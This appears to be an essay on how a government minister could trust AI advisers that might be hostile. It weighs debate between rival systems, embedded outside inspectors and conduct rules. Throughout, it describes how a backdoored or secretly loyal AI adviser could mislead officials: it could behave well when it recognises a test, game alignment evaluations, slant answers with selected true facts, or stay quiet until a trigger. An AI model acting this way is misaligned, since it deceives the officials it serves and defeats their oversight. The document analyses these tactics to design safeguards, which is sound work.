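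Even if a label made everyone more careful, it wouldn't help the minister decide which AI system to trust, because it would apply equally to the aligned adviser and the rival's. A more useful label would name the system and carry a digital signature that outsiders can't forge, so an unsigned message would be a visible breach. This would stop impostors, but a rival that controlled the official adviser could sign messages too.

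### Making advisers argue with each other

Courts hear both sides because each has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this succeeds. In their model, people with a stake in a decision can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Under those conditions, one biased adviser can be enough. Suppose a company wants its system on the grid, and the minister knows it has run cold-weather tests. If the company withholds the results, the minister can assume they are terrible. A company with mediocre results would show them to avoid that assumption, so only a company with the worst results gains nothing by showing them. But this works only if the minister knows what the adviser wants. If its aims are hidden, the minister can't tell whether a missing result would have favoured delay or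 deployment.

With two opposed advisers, the minister no longer needs to know this. Whoever wants a delay will produce the test results if they show danger, and the company will produce them if they show safety. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. When that holds, it hardly matters if the adviser arguing for delay is secretly a foreign agent, because the company will produce any evidence that adviser leaves out.

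The condition fails when none of the parties benefits from revealing the truth. Two AI companies competing for the grid contract will expose each other's faults, but neither will volunteer that the existing human operators would do better than both. The model also assumes that the parties have proof to show. Nobody can prove in advance how a new system will behave, so both sides will have to rely partly on argument.

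In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for judging such arguments. Two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's reasoning, and a human picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The judge has much less to check. Suppose one adviser says the new system failed three of its forty cold-weather tests, and the other replies that two of those three used outdated software. To check that reply, the minister's staff only need to open two log files.

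In a small demonstration of the proposal, a program given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 89% when two opposing programs chose which pixels to reveal.

In an early experiment with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short written arguments for both sides didn't help them answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using experienced human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges answering questions about a story they couldn't read in full were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

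Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People judging the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, so they could choose misleading passages but couldn't pass off invented ones as genuine.

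*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) is closer to the minister's case, because its judges already had opinions. They assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to one AI adviser or to two that argued opposite sides. Debate raised their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the topic. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views gained up to 15 points, while sceptics who had started out wrong gained about 5. If ministers are similar, debate will help least with the stubborn ones, whom a persuasive adviser is meant to win over.

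The evidence that debate helps people favour true claims is therefore fairly good, at least for questions with known answers. Debate also allows a clear rule that an AI system may argue for a decision only in front of an opponent. Any system that lobbies a minister with no opponent present has broken the rule, whatever its aims. An aligned adviser with a good case would lose little by waiting for an opponent, while a hostile one would lose the private conversations in which it is most effective.

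### When both advisers are wrong, or one argues better

Two advisers are less useful if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each would miss a dangerous fault in the grid system 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 4% of the time. But if the second missed 60% of the faults that the first missed, both would miss it 12% of the time. In those cases, the minister would hear two systems argue about cost without learning about the fault.

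Real models do make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying the advisers from different companies should help, but a rival could still mislead both by planting false web pages.

A difference in skill can also decide a debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the true side won roughly five times for every loss. Suppose the advantages of skill and truth add together as rating points do in chess. A hostile system skilled enough to beat its opponent five times out of six on a question with no right answer would then cancel the advantage of truth, and the minister would choose the true side only about half the time. Debate experiments usually match debaters of similar ability, but a foreign state might have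 the stronger model.

The minister could make each system argue for delay and then for deployment, so that greater skill helped both cases. But a hostile system could deliberately argue badly for the side it opposes. The systems should probably also submit their arguments at the same time, because when Carro and colleagues (2025) had AI judges assess AI debates, taking turns gave a significant advantage to the debater that spoke second.

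In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and intricate that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't say where. The judge can't tell this argument from a sound one that the opponent merely dislikes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proved that a different form of debate avoids this problem if tiny errors in the argument's steps wouldn't change its conclusion. That condition might hold for a failure rate based on hundreds of tests, but it might not hold for a warning about the grid, which could depend on one unlikely chain of faults.

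### Letting outsiders inspect the adviser

Unlike debate, which is meant to make an adviser's hidden aims matter less, inspection is meant to find them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, nearly the access its employees have. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

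The results so far show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An inspector is more useful to a minister when it is willing to disagree publicly with its host.

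However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company could remove anything from the assessment that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take its word for much of the evidence behind them.

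OpenAI began its own scheme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. This review is the part most relevant to a persuasive adviser.

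OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

None of these inspections is about AI advisers in government, but inspectors with similar access could tell a ministry how the company trained a particular version, whether they found signs of a hidden loyalty, and how likely the company's monitoring was to detect manipulation. The ministry could then check that it was running the same version. Their findings would not cover later updates, or instructions and documents that a contractor added after installation.

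Inspectors who see only the finished model may learn much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons, including that models may recognise when someone is testing them. A hostile model willing to wait would behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic problem is the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Cotra thinks outside inspectors have a valuable role but worries that talk of verifying and auditing claims is premature. If an AI adviser were labelled "certified" in 2026, a minister would probably take that as a much stronger assurance than inspectors could give.

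Still, inspection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 5% of the advisers offered to governments are hostile, every honest adviser passes inspection, and all the advisers that pass try to persuade officials equally often. The table shows how many of the advisers that pass are trustworthy.

| Hostile advisers that inspectors catch | Trustworthy share of advisers that pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% |
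| 50% | 97% |
| 75% | 99% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

If a bad decision does fifty times as much harm as a good one does good, and officials can't tell trustworthy advisers from hostile ones at all, the earlier formula requires about 98% of the advisers they hear to be trustworthy. To reach that share, inspectors would have to catch at least 62% of hostile advisers. If officials were half as likely to fall for bad persuasion as to accept good persuasion, catching 24% would be enough. Inspection and debate support each other because inspection reduces the number of hostile advisers officials hear, and debate makes officials better at telling good arguments from bad.

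The audit experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues can't show how often auditors would detect a loyalty that a foreign intelligence service has carefully hidden. A company that chooses its own inspector could also choose a lenient one.

### How leaders might come to trust an adviser

Few ministers will read an inspection report, so their trust will depend on who vouches for the AI adviser. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that leaders could have people they trust build the system, or at least audit it. A conservative politician might believe an unwelcome fact from an AI made by conservatives but dismiss it from one made by progressives. Shulman compared this to American election supervision, where both parties have representatives because neither would accept a referee from the other side.

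Agreement between rival systems could then persuade people who can't check the technology themselves. Suppose left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internals to find what it represents as true. If the results match, political bias is an unlikely explanation. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived, even though their religions have different creation stories.

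A minister could ask the same question of systems built by allies of the governing party, allies of the opposition and perhaps another country. If a rival controlled one system and changed its answer, the minister would see that it disagreed with the others. But agreement between the systems is weaker evidence if they learned from the same sources. Auditors chosen for their politics may also be good at finding political bias but poor at finding tampering by a foreign state.

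Shulman also proposed having a weaker but trusted model cross-examine a powerful system that nobody fully trusts, since following a correct argument is often easier than finding one. Officials could make both models follow rules, such as announcing how they will analyse data before they see it. To test the rules, researchers would train a strong AI to lie while obeying them, and governments would adopt the rules only if the lies failed. In early work, researchers tried something similar by having GPT-4 hide weaknesses in code and testing ways to catch them. Shulman described their progress as incremental.

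Public advice from a trusted AI could change a minister's behaviour without any private persuasion. Shulman gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians feared blame for buying vaccines that might not work. If everyone had known that a trusted AI recommended buying them, politicians could have defended themselves by citing its advice if the purchase went wrong, and would have looked worse for ignoring it. Similarly, a published forecast of a blackout might make the grid minister more afraid of deploying than of delaying.

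Backdoors are the main limit on these proposals. Someone can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal, then change sides. Shulman compared the problem to buying foreign software, where a country's security agencies may find one hidden weakness but can't be sure they have found them all. Even sharing the code and its history isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, though each extra record gives a saboteur another chance to slip up. The problem is worst early on, when one country or company is far ahead and doesn't want to hand over the model for others to examine.

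### Rules for the adviser's conduct

Governments could also require an adviser to speak only when asked, give the best case against its own view, keep a record that others can read, or use only verified claims. A hostile system can obey most of these rules and still mislead people.

| Rule | What a hostile adviser can do while obeying it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only when asked | Wait for a useful question and slant the answer | An unprompted message in the log |
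| Give the best opposing case | Copy the format, leaving out an argument nobody thinks of | Opponents read it and say what is missing |
| Keep a record that others can read | Behave well until a lie is worth the exposure | A missing or altered entry |
| Use only verified claims | Choose true facts that mislead | A claim with no source behind it |

Requiring AI advisers to answer only when asked is the easiest safeguard to enforce, but also the easiest for an untrustworthy adviser to comply with. It gives good and bad advisers alike fewer chances to persuade, so it does little to separate them. It could also do serious harm, because a minister who doesn't know that cold weather affects control systems won't ask about it. A reasonable compromise would let the adviser raise a danger once, in a standard written form, and treat any further unprompted appeal as a breach.

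Having an adviser present the opposing case protects the minister less than it seems to, because a hostile adviser can choose weak counterarguments, as the one in the forum essay did. The minister should therefore ask the other side to check how its case is presented. The company's engineers could read the adviser's case for deployment and say whether they would have put it that way, a test the economist Bryan Caplan has suggested for people who claim to understand their opponents. An honest adviser should usually pass, while a hostile one could pass only by giving the minister a good reason to reject its advice.

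A record helps most if its readers include someone who wants the truth known. A parliamentary committee with opposition members could read the full record, and the ministry could publish the evidence behind the final decision. Publishing every conversation would expose state secrets and show attackers how the minister thinks, and it might also deter the minister from asking embarrassing questions. A hostile adviser could still lie to the minister, but its arguments would have to persuade the minister and also withstand scrutiny from readers who want to find mistakes.

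Requiring an AI adviser to make only verified claims stops it from inventing facts, but it can still mislead by choosing which true facts to present. Such selection let GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories even when instructed to be truthful. The rule also makes advice slower and narrower. If the adviser detects a worrying pattern that nobody has tested for, the rule prevents it from reporting the pattern, though the minister should probably hear about it, along with how uncertain it is.

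### Protecting the people who talk to it

Other precautions treat conversation with a very persuasive AI as a hazard in itself. A weaker AI could rephrase everything the adviser says to remove some of its charm. Two people with different backgrounds could talk to the adviser together, with time limits and compulsory breaks. The adviser could keep no memory of whom it had talked to, so it couldn't learn each person's weaknesses over time. The people who talk to it could have no power over the decision, and someone else could have the means to switch it off within a minute.

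These measures seem better suited to staff who test new models than to a minister. Rephrasing an AI's advice removes flattery but leaves in any false failure rate. Memory limits are more promising, because the grid adviser needs to know about electricity but doesn't need to know what frightens the minister. But they would also make it a worse adviser when the minister's past decisions are relevant.

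A minister can't give up power over their own decision, but an aide could talk to the AI adviser and then brief the minister. That helps only if a persuaded aide is less persuasive than the AI. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, ordinary people were much less persuasive than GPT-5 when defending false answers, and somewhat less persuasive when defending true ones. Passing the case through a human might reduce a good adviser's influence somewhat and a bad adviser's much more. But the people in the experiments had to invent their own defence, whereas an aide would have one the AI had already written.

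These precautions are hard to test, because few researchers could afford to hire the world's best human persuaders. Researchers could instead have a strong model try to steer a weaker one that stands in for the official. But the strong model might succeed by using strange phrases that work only on machines, in which case researchers would learn little about human officials.

### The minister's decision with everything in place

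Suppose the government combines the best of these safeguards before the minister decides about the grid. Inspectors chosen by both the government and the opposition have examined the adviser. A second inspected system, from a different company, argues for deployment. Both systems have the original test logs and must link every factual claim to its source. They submit their arguments at the same time and question each other in front of an aide, and a parliamentary committee gets the record. The adviser may argue for delay only in this hearing and only until the end of winter.

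If the adviser is honest and the danger is real, it has a good chance of winning. It points to three failures in forty cold-weather tests. Its opponent blames outdated software for two of them, but the minister's staff check the logs and find that this is true of only one. To go ahead now, the minister would have to overrule evidence that the opposition will quote after any blackout. The adviser hasn't needed to time its appeal or use anything it has learned about the minister over two years.

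Now suppose the new system is safe, but a rival controls the adviser and wants to hold back the country's industry. If the adviser invents a failure rate, its opponent checks it against the log. If the rival makes a phone call using a copy of the prime minister's voice, the call carries no valid signature. If the adviser appeals to the minister in private, it visibly breaks its terms, even if everything it says is true.

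The rival could still get around these safeguards in several ways. It could tamper with the test logs, so that both advisers reason correctly from false figures. It could have its adviser stress three real but harmless failures and argue better than the opponent. The inspectors might miss a loyalty that stays hidden until the grid decision comes up. The rival could also have its own AI write talking points for a lobbyist to use over lunch with the minister, and none of the rules about AI advisers would apply because the lobbyist is human.

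The hearing also takes time, perhaps a week, and a hostile adviser could say that the danger is too urgent to wait. The minister could treat any request to skip the hearing as a warning sign, but an honest adviser would make the same request in a real emergency.
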